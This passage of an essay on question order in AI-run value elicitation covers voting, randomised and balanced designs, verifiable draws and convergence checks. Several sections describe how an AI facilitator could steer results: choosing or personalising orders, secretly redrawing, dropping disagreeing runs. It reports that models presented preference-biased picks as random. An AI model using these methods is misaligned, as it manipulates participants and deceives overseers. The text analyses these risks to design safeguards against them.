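| Order of presentation | Approvals for a | Approvals for b | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees a first | 5 | 3 | a |
| Everyone sees b first | 2 | 5 | b |
| Each voter sees their favourite first | 2 | 3 | b |

In the top row, all five approve a because they have nothing to compare it with. When b comes next, only the three who prefer it to a approve it. So a wins by five approvals to three, although a three-to-two majority prefers b. This happens even though the order was fixed in advance and was the same for everyone.

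Real people are unlikely to follow the model's rule so strictly. The closest evidence that Fioravanti and Terzopoulou cite is a 2025 paper by Radbruch and Schiprowski, who used the nearly random assignment of candidates to interviewers. Interviewers rated a candidate lower when the other candidates they saw were better. This supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show that it is all-or-nothing.

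Counting approvals differently would not solve the problem. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove that the only approval-based rules whose results never depend on the order are those that give the same result whatever people approve. Under any other rule, one voter's ballot must sometimes change the result, for example by being {a, b} instead of {a}. A voter who likes a best and finds both acceptable might submit {a} if a comes first and {a, b} if b comes first. The order would then decide the result, even if no other voter had this bias.

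Like List's theorem about groups, this one shows that order matters in some cases but not all. If people find only their favourite acceptable, they approve it and nothing else, whatever the order. Approval voting is also safe if more people rank one option first than find any one rival acceptable. It is never safe when everyone finds two or more options acceptable. That is likely in value elicitation, since few people would call honesty, safety or privacy unacceptable.

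### What the author of the list already knows

Fioravanti and Terzopoulou also ask how much a planner who chooses the order must know about the voters to exploit it. Under their demanding test, she can do so only if some order does at least as well for her as every other order in every case consistent with what she knows, and better than some other order in at least one such case.

| What the planner knows | Can she pass the test under approval voting? |
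|---|---|
| Nothing about the voters' preferences | No |
| How many voters find each option acceptable | In some cases |
| How many voters rank each option first | In some cases |
| Every voter's ranking and cut-off | Yes, unless every order gives the same result |

Suppose she wants a to win and knows only that all ten voters find a acceptable, while nine find each of the other options acceptable. If she shows a to everyone first, it gets ten approvals and no rival can get more than nine. She does not need to know which voter rejects which option. The paper's example with first choices is less worrying because everyone in it already likes a best and she only prevents a tie.

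The result in the top row is only partly reassuring. It shows that no order is best in every possible case for a planner who knows nothing about the voters, but she may not need one. In this model, moving an option to the front can only add to its own approvals and take approvals away from its rivals. A planner who only wants option a to win can therefore put it first without knowing anything about these particular voters, and this will never hurt its chances. She only needs to know how people in general respond to order, which an AI can learn from published survey experiments or earlier interviews.

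An AI facilitator may also know a good deal about each person. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how American and British respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international survey, would answer a question from their answers to others. It was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 72.7% for predictions based on the population as a whole, which need no answers from the participants. The advantage was larger on questions that divide people (71.1% against 58.7%). An agenda-setter could use such predictions to sway a group even if they were wrong about many of its members.

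Fixing the order before any answer is given offers little protection if the AI writing the list has already read years of the participants' messages. The protection depends on what the author of the list knew when writing it. An AI that can predict people well may get much the same power from a fixed order as from an adaptive agenda. In the earlier example about eating meat, a facilitator that knows someone's inclinations can put the statement it wants them to give up at the end of the list, even a month before the interview.

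Orders fixed in advance can still be used to steer the result if they differ between participants. Suppose that two participants find options a, b and c acceptable, but one ranks them a, b, c and the other b, a, c. Under the anchoring model, c gets approvals only if it comes first. If both participants see the same order, the option in second place then also gets two approvals, so c can at best tie. With personal orders, the facilitator can show c, a, b to the first participant and c, b, a to the second. Each participant then approves c and their own favourite, so c wins with two approvals to one each for a and b, even though both participants like it least. A commitment to fixed orders should therefore also ban personal orders, unless someone other than the facilitator assigns them.

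### What a fixed order costs

The main drawback of a fixed order is the loss of useful follow-up questions. Someone who says religion plays no part in their life still has to answer the questions about prayer, and someone who gives a surprising answer gets no chance to explain it. A fixed interview also has to be longer to cover the same ground as an adaptive one, and people answer less carefully as a questionnaire goes on.

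*VISTA* gives some idea of the difference. After each answer, the system picks the question it estimates will be most informative about the person's other answers, and it stops when the remaining questions are likely to add too little information. On the World Values Survey, it asked an average of 8.1 out of 131 questions and kept about 94% of the improvement in prediction that came from a person's full set of answers. On a second survey, about medicine, science, risk and general beliefs about the world, it asked about a quarter of the questions and kept 62.5% of the improvement.

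The sixteenfold difference in the first result overstates how much longer a fixed interview has to be. Xu and colleagues compared their system with the full questionnaire and with other adaptive methods, but not with a fixed list of eight well-chosen questions. On the World Values Survey, the first question alone gave 43.5% of the improvement, and a fixed list could have used the same question because the system chose it before anyone had answered anything. The experiment also replayed answers that people had already given in the survey's own order, so it could not detect whether the system's order would have changed those answers, which is the risk that a fixed order is meant to limit.

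A fixed list of questions probably works less well the more participants differ. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) compares an adaptive method with a system that learned by trial and error which questions to ask users about their preferences. On one set of mathematics problems, that system ended up asking everyone the same questions. Such sequences can work when many users share the same preferences, but they fail when preferences vary. In value elicitation, a fixed list would then work worst for people with the least common views, whom population averages also describe worst.

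A facilitator can skip some questions without changing their order. Shah and Yu (2026), in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, study a procedure in which each voter names their first choice, then their second, and so on, and only the number of questions varies. One of their methods stops questioning a voter once they have ranked every option that can still win. The whole process ends once no further answer could change the winner, so stopping early gives the facilitator no influence over the result.

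They compare the number of questions a method asks with the fewest that could have settled the result in hindsight. Asking everyone for a complete ranking can take m times this minimum, where m is the number of options. For the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, their best method guarantees a factor that grows only with the square root of m. For rules that always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one, every method's worst-case factor grows at least in proportion to m. In the worst case, then, adaptive questioning helps least under these rules.

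A facilitator could keep real follow-up questions by publishing a branching plan, which states in advance what it will ask after each possible answer. Such a plan can save participants a great many questions, and anyone could still check that the facilitator had followed it. But publishing the plan does not protect participants if an agenda-setter with a stake in the result writes it, and in that case a branching plan is more dangerous than a fixed list. Ali and colleagues explain that someone who can commit to such a plan gets her favourite among all the options that any chain of majority votes could reach, even if the voters look ahead. She does at least as well as with a fixed list or an adaptive agenda, because she can respond to every vote and also commit to threats that she would not otherwise carry out.

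## Drawing the order at random

A fixed agenda stops the facilitator from adapting to the answers, but whoever writes the list can still choose an order that steers people. A random agenda removes that choice. The organisers state the permitted orders and draw one by lot, so the AI cannot use what it knows about the participants to pick the order.

### How to run the draw

1. Settle the questions and their wording.
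2. List the permitted orders and number them.
3. Publish the rule that turns a random number into one of these orders.
4. Name the source of the random number and the time at which it will appear.
5. Publish the number and the resulting order.
6. Run the interviews in that order, and let outsiders check the transcripts against it.

The questions should be final before their order is drawn, because a facilitator that could still edit them afterwards could word them to suit that order. Center for Civic Design's *Ballot Order* (2025), a guide for American election offices, similarly recommends publishing a random ballot order only after the deadline for candidates to register. If participants are to get different orders, the list of participants should also close before the draw. Otherwise the facilitator could recruit the people whom a particular order would steer most.

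Some questions only make sense after others. For example, "Which of these reasons matters most to you?" has to come after the question that asks for the reasons. Four questions can be arranged in 24 orders, and requiring one question to come before another leaves 12. The organisers can number these from 1 to 12, divide a very large random number by 12, and add 1 to the remainder to get the number of the order to use.

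A facilitator can also steer by restricting which orders are permitted. In the earlier example about eating meat, a person gives up whichever of the principle, the fact and the permission comes last, so each has a one in three chance of being given up if all six orders are permitted. Suppose the facilitator makes the reasonable-sounding argument that the principle should come before the fact, because the fact only matters to people who accept the principle. Of the three orders that remain, the fact comes last in two and the permission in one, so the chance of giving up the fact doubles and the principle is never given up. The organisers should therefore permit every order that makes sense, and ask for a reason for each exclusion.

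### What a draw does to group votes

Suppose the organisers draw the agenda at random for Kim, Lee and Sam, whose preferences form a majority cycle. The option introduced last always wins, and each option is equally likely to come last, so A, B and C each win with probability one third. An agenda-setter who wants A can no longer ensure that it wins. But the result is as arbitrary as before, because whichever option wins, two of the three participants would have preferred one of the others. The same would be true of a much larger group split equally among the same three rankings.

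If people vote sincerely, meaning for whichever of the two options they prefer, a Condorcet winner wins from any place on the agenda, so the draw makes no difference.

With more options, the chances need not be equal. If the three voters from the previous section vote sincerely on w, x, y and z in a random order, y wins under 10 of the 24 possible orders, x and z under 6 each, and w under 2. The draw therefore cuts the agenda-setter's chance of getting her favourite, w, from certainty to one in twelve, but w can still win even though every voter prefers z to w.

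### One order for everybody or many

A series of group votes needs a single agenda, but when people answer separately, the organisers can draw a new order for each person. This can greatly change each option's chance of winning. In Fioravanti and Terzopoulou's example of approval voting, two voters prefer project a, three prefer project b, and each voter approves both their favourite and the first project they see. If everyone gets the same randomly drawn order, a and b each have an even chance of winning. If each voter gets a separate draw, b wins with probability 1/2, a wins with probability 3/16, and otherwise they tie.

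With 5,000 voters in the same proportions, a single draw still gives option a an even chance of winning. Separate draws give option b about 4,000 approvals and option a about 3,500, so option a has almost no chance of winning.

Separate draws average the order effect but don't remove it. In this model, someone who finds every option acceptable approves their second favourite only if it comes before their favourite, which happens half the time. They approve their third favourite only if it comes before both options they prefer, which happens a third of the time. In a large group, each option in effect earns one point for a first place, half a point for a second and a third of a point for a third. This scoring rule is defensible, but nobody chose it. If these voters had simply approved every option they found acceptable, the options would have tied.

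When a single random draw sets the order of a ballot, nobody can arrange to be first, but the candidate who is first still gets extra votes. Before each election, California draws the 26 letters in random order, and ballots list candidates by the resulting alphabet. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, studied 29,076 local elections held there between 1995 and 2021. Coming first added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote, after adjusting for the number of candidates, and 4.7 to 5.8 points to the chance of winning. The Australia Institute's *Is there a benefit to coming first on the ballot?* puts the advantage at about one point in Australian federal elections, which also draw the order by lot.

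Among non-incumbents, the advantage also varied by race, from 1.2 points for white candidates to 1.9 for nonwhite candidates. Freeder and colleagues think that candidates whom voters would otherwise overlook gain more from the attention. If unfamiliar values also gain more from coming first, some of that difference would remain in the totals even if every value came first equally often.

### Balanced designs

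When each participant's order is drawn separately, some questions may land in a given position more often than others, especially in a small group. A balanced design avoids this by putting every question in each position equally often. This is usually done with a Latin square, a grid in which each question appears once in every row and once in every column. Here are two Latin squares for four questions, where each row is the order for a quarter of the participants.

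| Participant | Simple rotation | Balanced for neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A, B, D, C |
| 2 | B, C, D, A | B, C, A, D |
| 3 | C, D, A, B | C, D, B, A |
| 4 | D, A, B, C | D, A, C, B |

Both designs put each question in each position once. But in the simple rotation, B comes straight after A in three of the four orders, so if A affects the answer to B, it will do so for most participants. In the second design, each question comes straight after each of the others exactly once. The organisers must still decide at random which question is A and which participant gets which row.

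Balanced designs work poorly when some questions presuppose others, because a question that must follow another can never come first. One solution is to treat such a pair as a single item.

Australian elections have used this kind of balancing for decades. Voters in Tasmania and the Australian Capital Territory (ACT) rank the candidates, and some simply number a party's column from top to bottom. Both places use Robson rotation, which prints several versions of the ballot paper so that each candidate appears at the top equally often. Hawkey (2008), in *A discussion paper on Robson rotation in Tasmania*, describes a flaw in the original rotation. With five candidates there were five versions, and candidate D was directly below B on the version with B at the top. If B was eliminated, the top-to-bottom votes on that version all passed to D, who then benefited from two of the five versions.

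In a sample of ballot papers from the ACT's 1998 election, 22.6% were numbered straight down the column, and the electoral commission concluded that such votes had helped two members win their seats. The ACT moved to 60 versions for columns of five and 420 for columns of seven, although perfect balance would take all 120 or 5,040 permutations. Tasmania, where the rate was 8.3% in the 2006 sample, now uses twice as many versions as there are candidates, according to ECANZ's *Proportional Representation*, a guide from Australia's electoral authorities. Hawkey had described a way to do this by pairing each version with another that keeps the top name and reverses the order of the rest. This guarantees that the last two candidates left in the count share the straight-down votes equally, as long as none of those ballots have already been used to elect somebody else.

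*Fair votes in practice* (2023) suggests an even simpler scheme for elections in which voters rank candidates, drawing one order and alternating it with its reverse. Each candidate then comes before each of the others half the time. But with three candidates, the middle one stays in the middle, so it never gets the advantage of coming first.

### What balancing achieved in a survey about AI

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time, although the order was random.

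The first proposal therefore had an 11.6-point lead unrelated to its content. Respondents preferred safety to innovation by about 12 points, but preferred governments to firms, and international rules to national ones, by only about 3. A facilitator that always listed the proposals for self-regulation by firms first could probably have reversed the result on who should regulate. In the actual survey, respondents still favoured the first proposal, but each feature appeared equally often in the first and second proposals, so the advantage of coming first cancelled out when features were compared.

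Each respondent also answered questions about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, with the three topics in random order. The preference for government control was about 4 points stronger when a topic came second than when it came first, and about 3 points stronger when it came third. These shifts are as large as the overall preference. The published average combines the three positions, so a survey that covered each topic alone might have found a different figure. The preference for safety did not change significantly with position, so that result depends much less on the survey's design.

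### Why the AI should not make the draw

An AI that draws the order in private can redraw until it gets the result it is steering toward, then publish only that last draw, which looks as random as any other. In the three-option cycle, an AI steering toward A has a one in three chance of getting A on the first draw, an 87% chance of getting it at least once in five draws, and a 98% chance in ten.

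Even without redrawing, a language model may not choose at random. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Value Leakage* with 100 leisure activities for a group of friends in Los Angeles. They asked each model to score every activity from 0 to 100 by how much it liked it. In separate conversations, they gave the model two activities at a time, across 10,000 pairings, and asked it to pick one completely at random. If the model picked at random, it would choose high-scoring and low-scoring activities equally often, so its choices would have a correlation of about zero with its scores.

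| What GPT-5.5 could use | Correlation between its scores and its picks |
|---|---|
| No tools | 0.82 |
| A clock accurate to a millionth of a second | 0.53 |
| A fair coin flip | 0.14 |

A model can use the clock to choose randomly between two activities, for example by picking the first if the last digit is even and the second if it is odd, but it must set the rule before looking at the time. GPT-5.5 often read the clock first and chose the rule afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 clearly did this when choosing between climbing a mountain, which it had scored at 73, and an expensive table at a nightclub, which it had scored at 20.5. In one run it took an even number to mean the mountain. In another, where that rule would have led to the nightclub, it used a different rule and got the mountain again. A coin leaves less room for this, probably because everyone expects heads to mean the first option.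 No such convention exists for the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten questions, so the organisers need to publish the rule before the number exists.

The models usually presented these picks as random. Betley and colleagues also considered whether the models were picking what they thought best for the user. The models' stated preferences generally explained the picks better, but these were too closely related to their views of what was best for the user to rule out that explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting, and newer models tended to do better across the paper's tests. But a user who sees a single draw cannot tell whether the model is biased.

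A model's picks can also be predictable without reflecting any goal. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, gave four models 4,442 requests of the form "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each. Depending on the model, between 35.8% and 77.7% of the requests produced the same answer more than 65% of the time. They then put each request in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, and only about a quarter of the favourite answers persisted. One small model's answer was "monarch" every time for the direct request and 93% of the time in the everyday versions. The frequency of its favourite random number, 42, fell from 73% to 13%. These were open-ended choices, not orders of questions, and the sampling setting made repetition somewhat more likely. But the results suggest that someone who knows a model well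 could predict its "random" agenda, or change it by rephrasing the request.

### Random numbers that anyone can check

The safest draw uses a number that neither the AI nor the organisers control. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes how the Internet's main standards body can pick members of a committee from a pool of volunteers. The organisers first publish a numbered list of the volunteers. They then announce which future public numbers they will use, such as government lottery results, and exactly how a computer will turn them into a selection. Once those numbers are published, anyone can repeat the calculation. The same method can set the order of questions.

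Public randomness beacons supply random numbers more regularly. NIST, the American standards institute, and the University of Colorado Boulder created one that broadcasts numbers from a quantum experiment, in which detectors 110 metres apart measure pairs of entangled photons. Each successful run yields 512 random bits, far more than a questionnaire needs. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the beacon succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts over 40 days, and that it records each step publicly so that tampering can be detected. Because attempts can fail, it helps to state in advance what happens if the chosen number never appears, since somebody would otherwise have to pick a replacement.

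The Center for Civic Design prefers bingo cages and lottery machines because spectators can understand them, whereas a computer program is not transparent. It also objects that a program will not give the same result twice. This applies to a private generator, but not to a published calculation on a public number. Still, a lottery machine may persuade more participants than a quantum experiment.

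If the parties trust no outside source, they can use a commit-then-reveal scheme. Suppose the AI's developer, a participants' group and an auditor need to pick one of six orders. Each secretly chooses a number from 0 to 5, adds a long string of random characters, and publishes a hash of the two together. Nobody can work out the number from the hash, but a party that later announces a different number will be caught. Without the extra characters, anyone could find the number by trying all six. After all three have published their hashes, they reveal their numbers. If these are 4, 5 and 1, the total is 10, and dividing by 6 leaves a remainder of 4, which selects the order. The result is random as long as at least one party chose at random and kept its number secret until the reveal.

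The last party to reveal can work out the result before anyone else and may refuse to continue if it dislikes the result. If the others then start again, that party gets a second draw. The rules therefore need a penalty for refusing, or a fallback that the refusing party cannot predict.

### When an assistant gains by randomising

A random order does not always work against the facilitator. *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) studies an assistant that helps a user choose from a set of options but has its own interest in the outcome. The assistant knows what each option is worth to itself but nothing about the user's tastes. It can repeatedly split the remaining options into groups until one option is left. Each time, the user sees only the average value of each group and picks the best group. The paper proves that the assistant needs only one kind of question,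 "Do you want this option, or something else?"

Suppose three options are worth 10, 5 and 1 to the assistant. Banchio and colleagues divide the assistant's expected payoff by the most it could have earned if it had known the user's tastes. The guarantee is the lowest value of this ratio across all possible user tastes.

In the hardest cases, the user values the option least profitable to the assistant at 1, one of the other two at 1/2, and the last at 0. If the assistant first proposes the option the user values at 1/2, the other two also average 1/2, and the user accepts because the model breaks ties in the assistant's favour. If the assistant starts with either of the others, the user ends up with the option worth 1 to the assistant.

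Let p be the probability that the assistant begins with the option worth 10, and q the probability that it begins with the one worth 5. It never needs to begin with the option worth 1, since it ends up there whenever the others fail. If the user values the first option at 1/2, the assistant earns 10 with probability p and 1 otherwise, which gives it this share of the best possible payoff:

p + (1 − p)/10

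If the user values the second option at 1/2, the share is:

q + (1 − q)/5

The linear program finds the probabilities p and q, with p + q = 1, that maximize the smaller of these two shares. Raising p increases the first share and reduces the second, so the best choice makes them equal. Setting 0.1 + 0.9p equal to 0.2 + 0.8(1 − p) gives p = 9/17 and q = 8/17. The guarantee is 49/85, or about 57.6%.

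The best fixed order begins with the option worth 10. It does worst with a user who would have accepted the second option, where the assistant gets 1 instead of 5, so its guarantee is only 20%. Randomising the order nearly triples that guarantee. For comparison, the table includes a draw in which an outside party gives each option an equal chance of coming first.

| First proposal | Assistant's guarantee | Chance the user gets their favourite, if they value the 10 option at 1/2 | The same, if they value the 5 option at 1/2 |
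|---|---|---|---|
| Always the option worth 10 | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| The assistant's own lottery | 57.6% | 47% | 53% |
| Equal chances for all three | 40% | 67% | 67% |

In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares the fixed order to a waiter who always starts by recommending the most expensive dish, which persuades some customers and loses the rest. Varying the recommendation is a way to steer people whose tastes are unknown. A facilitator that varies its own order can therefore still steer the user, so somebody else has to set the probabilities, without regard to what the facilitator wants. Even the equal draw does not protect the user completely, because in both hard cases it leaves a one in three chance of accepting an option worth half as much as their favourite.

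This model assumes that the user cannot inspect the options one by one or guess why the assistant is proposing something, and that the assistant knows nothing about the user. A facilitator that can predict people's answers would have less reason to randomise.

### What a random order costs

A random order can make an interview hard to follow, because it may jump from privacy to religion and back, or ask about an exception before the participant has thought about the rule. Grouping related questions into blocks helps, as in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, where each of the three topics had its own short introduction. A follow-up question can also stay directly after the question it follows. But closely related questions are often the ones that affect each other, like the two about Communist and American reporters. The organisers should therefore randomise the order within each block as well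 as the order of the blocks, wherever the questions would still make sense.

Hawkey worried that thousands of ballot versions would cause printing errors and delays. An AI interviewer avoids those problems, but random ordering still makes people hard to compare. Two participants may disagree because they answered the questions in different orders, and an average across participants doesn't help someone who wants to know what the interview revealed about them.

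Randomising the order of questions does not by itself make a survey's overall average less precise. With 1,000 people and an evenly divided yes-or-no question, the margin of error is about 3 points whether or not everyone gets the same order. The organisers need a larger sample if they want to measure the effect of each order. If the 1,000 people are split evenly between two orders, each group of 500 has a margin of more than 4 points, and the difference between the groups has a margin of about 6. Four questions can be asked in 24 orders, and splitting the same 1,000 people among all of them would give groups of about 42, each with a margin of 15 points.

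Some people object to any use of chance in public decisions. Electoral Reform Australia's *Is the Robson Rotation a Turn too Far?* argues that the luck of the draw should not decide who gets into parliament. It proposes rotating the order of names across ballots, which works when many people vote separately but does not help a group caught in a majority cycle, because the group can follow only one agenda. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou add that random procedures may raise doubts about transparency and legitimacy, and that a public decision may need to be sound every time, not just on average.

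A verifiable draw addresses the doubt about transparency, but it does not guarantee a sound result every time. The organisers may not know whether the order drawn affected the result, because a single run shows the winner under only one order. To find out whether other orders would have produced the same winner, they need further runs or a full set of rankings.

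## Testing whether different orders reach the same result

A convergence check runs the same elicitation under several orders and compares the results. Before the first run, the organisers have to state what counts as the same result. They might compare which option wins, how the options rank, or what share of people support each one. Results from two orders can agree on one measure and disagree on another, so a facilitator that picked the measure afterwards could often report agreement.

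The organisers can use a different group of people for each order, interview one person several times, or simulate the participants.

### Parallel groups of people

In a parallel-group test, the organisers randomly assign participants to groups and ask each group the questions in a different order. Each participant answers only once, so memories of an earlier interview cannot affect the comparison.

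Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, used this design to test whether philosophical training protects people from order effects. In one pair of dilemmas, a bystander saves five people from a runaway trolley, in one case by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person and in the other by pushing someone in front of it. Among professional philosophers, 54% rated the two acts as morally equal when diverting came first, and 73% did when pushing came first. Other academics and people outside universities showed shifts of about the same size.

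Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects for a second experiment, published in 2015 in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. Some compared diverting with pushing, and others compared diverting with dropping a person onto the track through a trapdoor.

| Acts compared | Rated them equal when diverting came first | Rated them equal when diverting came second |
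|---|---|---|
| Diverting and pushing | 24% | 45% |
| Diverting and dropping | 46% | 70% |

Changing the order moved both figures by more than 20 points. But if the organisers had looked only at what most people thought, the second pair would have failed the check and the first would have passed, because a majority saw a moral difference in both orders.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of their participants to reflect and to consider other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest, but the study found no sign that the order affected them less. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who called themselves experts on these dilemmas, or who said that they already had a stable opinion. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that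 later studies have confirmed the findings. Asking participants whether their views are settled is therefore no substitute for testing different orders.

Parallel groups differ by chance, which weakens the comparison between them. If 52% of a population favours an option, a random group of 500 will have a majority against it about one time in six, whatever order the questions are in. Giving two groups the questions in the same order shows how much disagreement to expect from chance alone.

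A test with small groups can also miss a real effect. With 500 people per group and opinion evenly divided, a true gap of 6 points would reach statistical significance slightly less than half the time. The organisers would need about 1,090 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran into this problem. In their 2012 study, the order of the dilemmas had also affected whether philosophers later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect. Support was 62% in one order and 46% in the other. In the second experiment, it was 59% and 62%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among the philosophers tested under the conditions closest to the original, it was 55% and 54%. Although these percentages nearly match, this group had only 66 people, so the margin of error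 was wide enough to include the original 16-point effect.

### Repeated interviews with one person

To find out whether a particular person's result depends on the order of the questions, the facilitator has to interview that person again in a different order, because comparing groups does not show this. However, the person may remember the first interview.

Someone who remembers their answers may repeat them to seem consistent. The first interview may also have removed the conflict that made the order matter. Suppose the person from the earlier example, whose views about eating meat conflict, concludes in the first interview that eating meat is wrong and stands by that. They begin the second interview accepting the principle and the fact and rejecting the permission. These views are consistent, so every order now leads to the same conclusion. Both interviews therefore reach the same result,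 even though a different order in the first could have led the person to give up the principle or the fact instead.

Waiting longer between interviews gives people time to forget, but also time to change their minds for reasons unrelated to the order. Repeating the original order with some participants helps measure how often that happens.

Memory may be less of a problem than it seems. In the 2015 experiment, 77% of the philosophers already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, so they could have reported their earlier views, but the order affected them as much as anyone else. This may not hold for people who answered the same questions last week rather than reading about a dilemma years ago.

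### Simulated participants

Simulated participants don't remember other runs unless someone gives them that memory, and an AI can interview them thousands of times at little cost. However, the check is reliable only to the extent that they answer as real people would.

A simulation that stores one predicted answer to each question will miss any order effects in the real person's answers, because it gives the same answers in every order. If a language model plays the person and sees the earlier questions, its answers may vary with order, but not necessarily in the way a human's would. In Kang's pilot, a small model's answers varied far less than a human population's, which is one reason to doubt that a model would reproduce human order effects.

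Simulated participants also have to answer independently. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had language models assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude answered first, but only 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did.

The difference came mostly from imitation. Each time another model had already given a verdict in the same round, GPT-4.1's odds of choosing that verdict rose about ninefold. They rose about fivefold for Gemini 2.0 Flash and hardly at all for Claude. Yet when GPT-4.1 and Claude answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 later changed its verdict in only 3.1% of debates. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once, and newer models have replaced all three. But the result is a good reason to keep each run of a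 convergence check hidden from the others.

### Simulated reflection

Extrapolating people's values requires modelling how they would reflect, as well as what they would answer now. Many philosophers describe reflection as a search for reflective equilibrium, in which a person goes back and forth between particular judgements and general principles, adjusting each until they fit.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned this idea into a computer model. The simulated person has a set of commitments, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory, which is a set of principles. In the main examples, each combination of the two gets this score:

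0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply a lot, and faithfulness is higher when more of the original commitments are kept. The program finds the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats these steps until neither changes.

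In one example with seven sentences, the first two are rival principles. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6. Sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. The simulated person starts out accepting sentences 3 to 7. The two principles do equally well, so the program breaks the tie at random. The person can end up accepting sentence 4 and rejecting 6, or the reverse. This resembles List's strong path-dependence, except that it comes from a random tie-break rather than the order of the questions.

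Beisbart and colleagues also ran the program from 500 random starting points, and 95% of the runs ended with the highest possible score. Two runs from the same starting point can both reach that score and still end with opposite commitments, as in the example, so the 95% figure does not measure how often runs reach the same result.

Later simulations with the same model measured convergence directly. The results cover only outcomes that had the highest score and in which the theory implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else. Of 13,621 random starting points that could lead to such an outcome, about 77% led to just one, regardless of how ties were broken. For the other 23%, tie-breaks alone could change what the simulated person ended up believing. Different starting commitments made agreement much rarer. Of 2,444 pairs in which each starting point led to a single outcome, only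 27% reached the same one.

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses a different model, in which every individual is guaranteed to reach equilibrium, and finds that a community still rarely settles on a small number of equilibria. These rates should not be applied to real people. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, which compares variants of Beisbart and colleagues' model, warns that the results depend heavily on details such as the number of sentences and the weights in the score. An AI that chose those details could influence whether its simulated people converge.

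### How many orders to try

Suppose that most orders lead to the same result, but a share e of them would change it. One randomly drawn order misses these exceptions with probability 1 − e. If the organisers draw N orders independently, they all miss with probability:

(1 − e)^N

If e is 1% and N is 300, this comes to about 4.9%. So if 300 runs all agree, we can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of orders would change the result. But ten questions have 3,628,800 possible orders, so as many as 36,288 orders could still change it.

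| Random runs that all agree | Share of orders that could still change the result (95% level) | Approximate number of such orders for ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 939,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 345,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 107,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 36,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3,600 |

Agreement in a sample of orders protects a randomly drawn order but not one that the AI selects. Suppose the organisers do 300 runs in a pilot study and all of them agree. If they then draw the order for the real elicitation by lot, that order has at most about a 1% chance of being an exception. If the AI selects the order, the AI needs only one exception that suits it, and it may have some 36,000 to choose from. If 1% of orders are exceptions, an AI that can simulate the participants would find one after about 100 random tries on average.

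The organisers could instead let the AI run the real elicitation in its chosen order, then compare the result with those of runs in random orders. If the AI had picked one of the few orders that lead to an unusual result, nearly all the random runs would reach a different one. But the random runs would already give the organisers a result, so they would have little reason to let the AI choose an order at all.

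The calculation also assumes that each run accurately shows the result its question order leads to, and that the organisers see every run. If a facilitator could secretly drop runs whose results differed, it could always report agreement.

With real people, 300 runs would take 150,000 participants at 500 per group, or 300 hours of one person's time at an hour per run. In practice, only simulations can supply that many runs, and then errors in the simulation probably matter more than the number of orders. Even simulations can't easily rule out rare exceptions by sampling. To have a 95% chance of catching a single exception among all the orders of ten questions, the organisers would have to run 95% of them, or about 3.4 million. Four questions have only 24 orders, so the organisers can try them all.

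### When sampling is unnecessary

If the organisers have everyone's complete ranking of the options, a computer can find the possible results without trying every order. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) shows how to do this for two procedures, assuming that people vote sincerely. In the amendment procedure, which most of the earlier voting examples used, the winner of each vote faces the next option on the agenda. In the successive procedure, the group considers one option at a time and accepts the first that a majority prefers to all the options still to come.

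For both procedures, Bredereck and colleagues found algorithms that determine whether any agenda would make a given option win and, if so, construct one. The algorithms run in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the numbers of voters and options. For 1,000 voters and ten options, they take on the order of 100,000 steps.

For the amendment procedure, the search can start from the chosen option, list the options it beats, add the options that those beat, and so on. If the list eventually includes every option, reversing it gives an agenda that elects the chosen one. In the earlier four-option example, w beats x, x beats y, and y beats z, so the agenda z, y, x, w elects w.

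For the successive procedure, the search builds the agenda from the back, starting with the chosen option. It then repeatedly adds to the front any option that a majority does not prefer to everything already placed. If it can place all the options this way, the group will reject every other option before reaching the chosen one.

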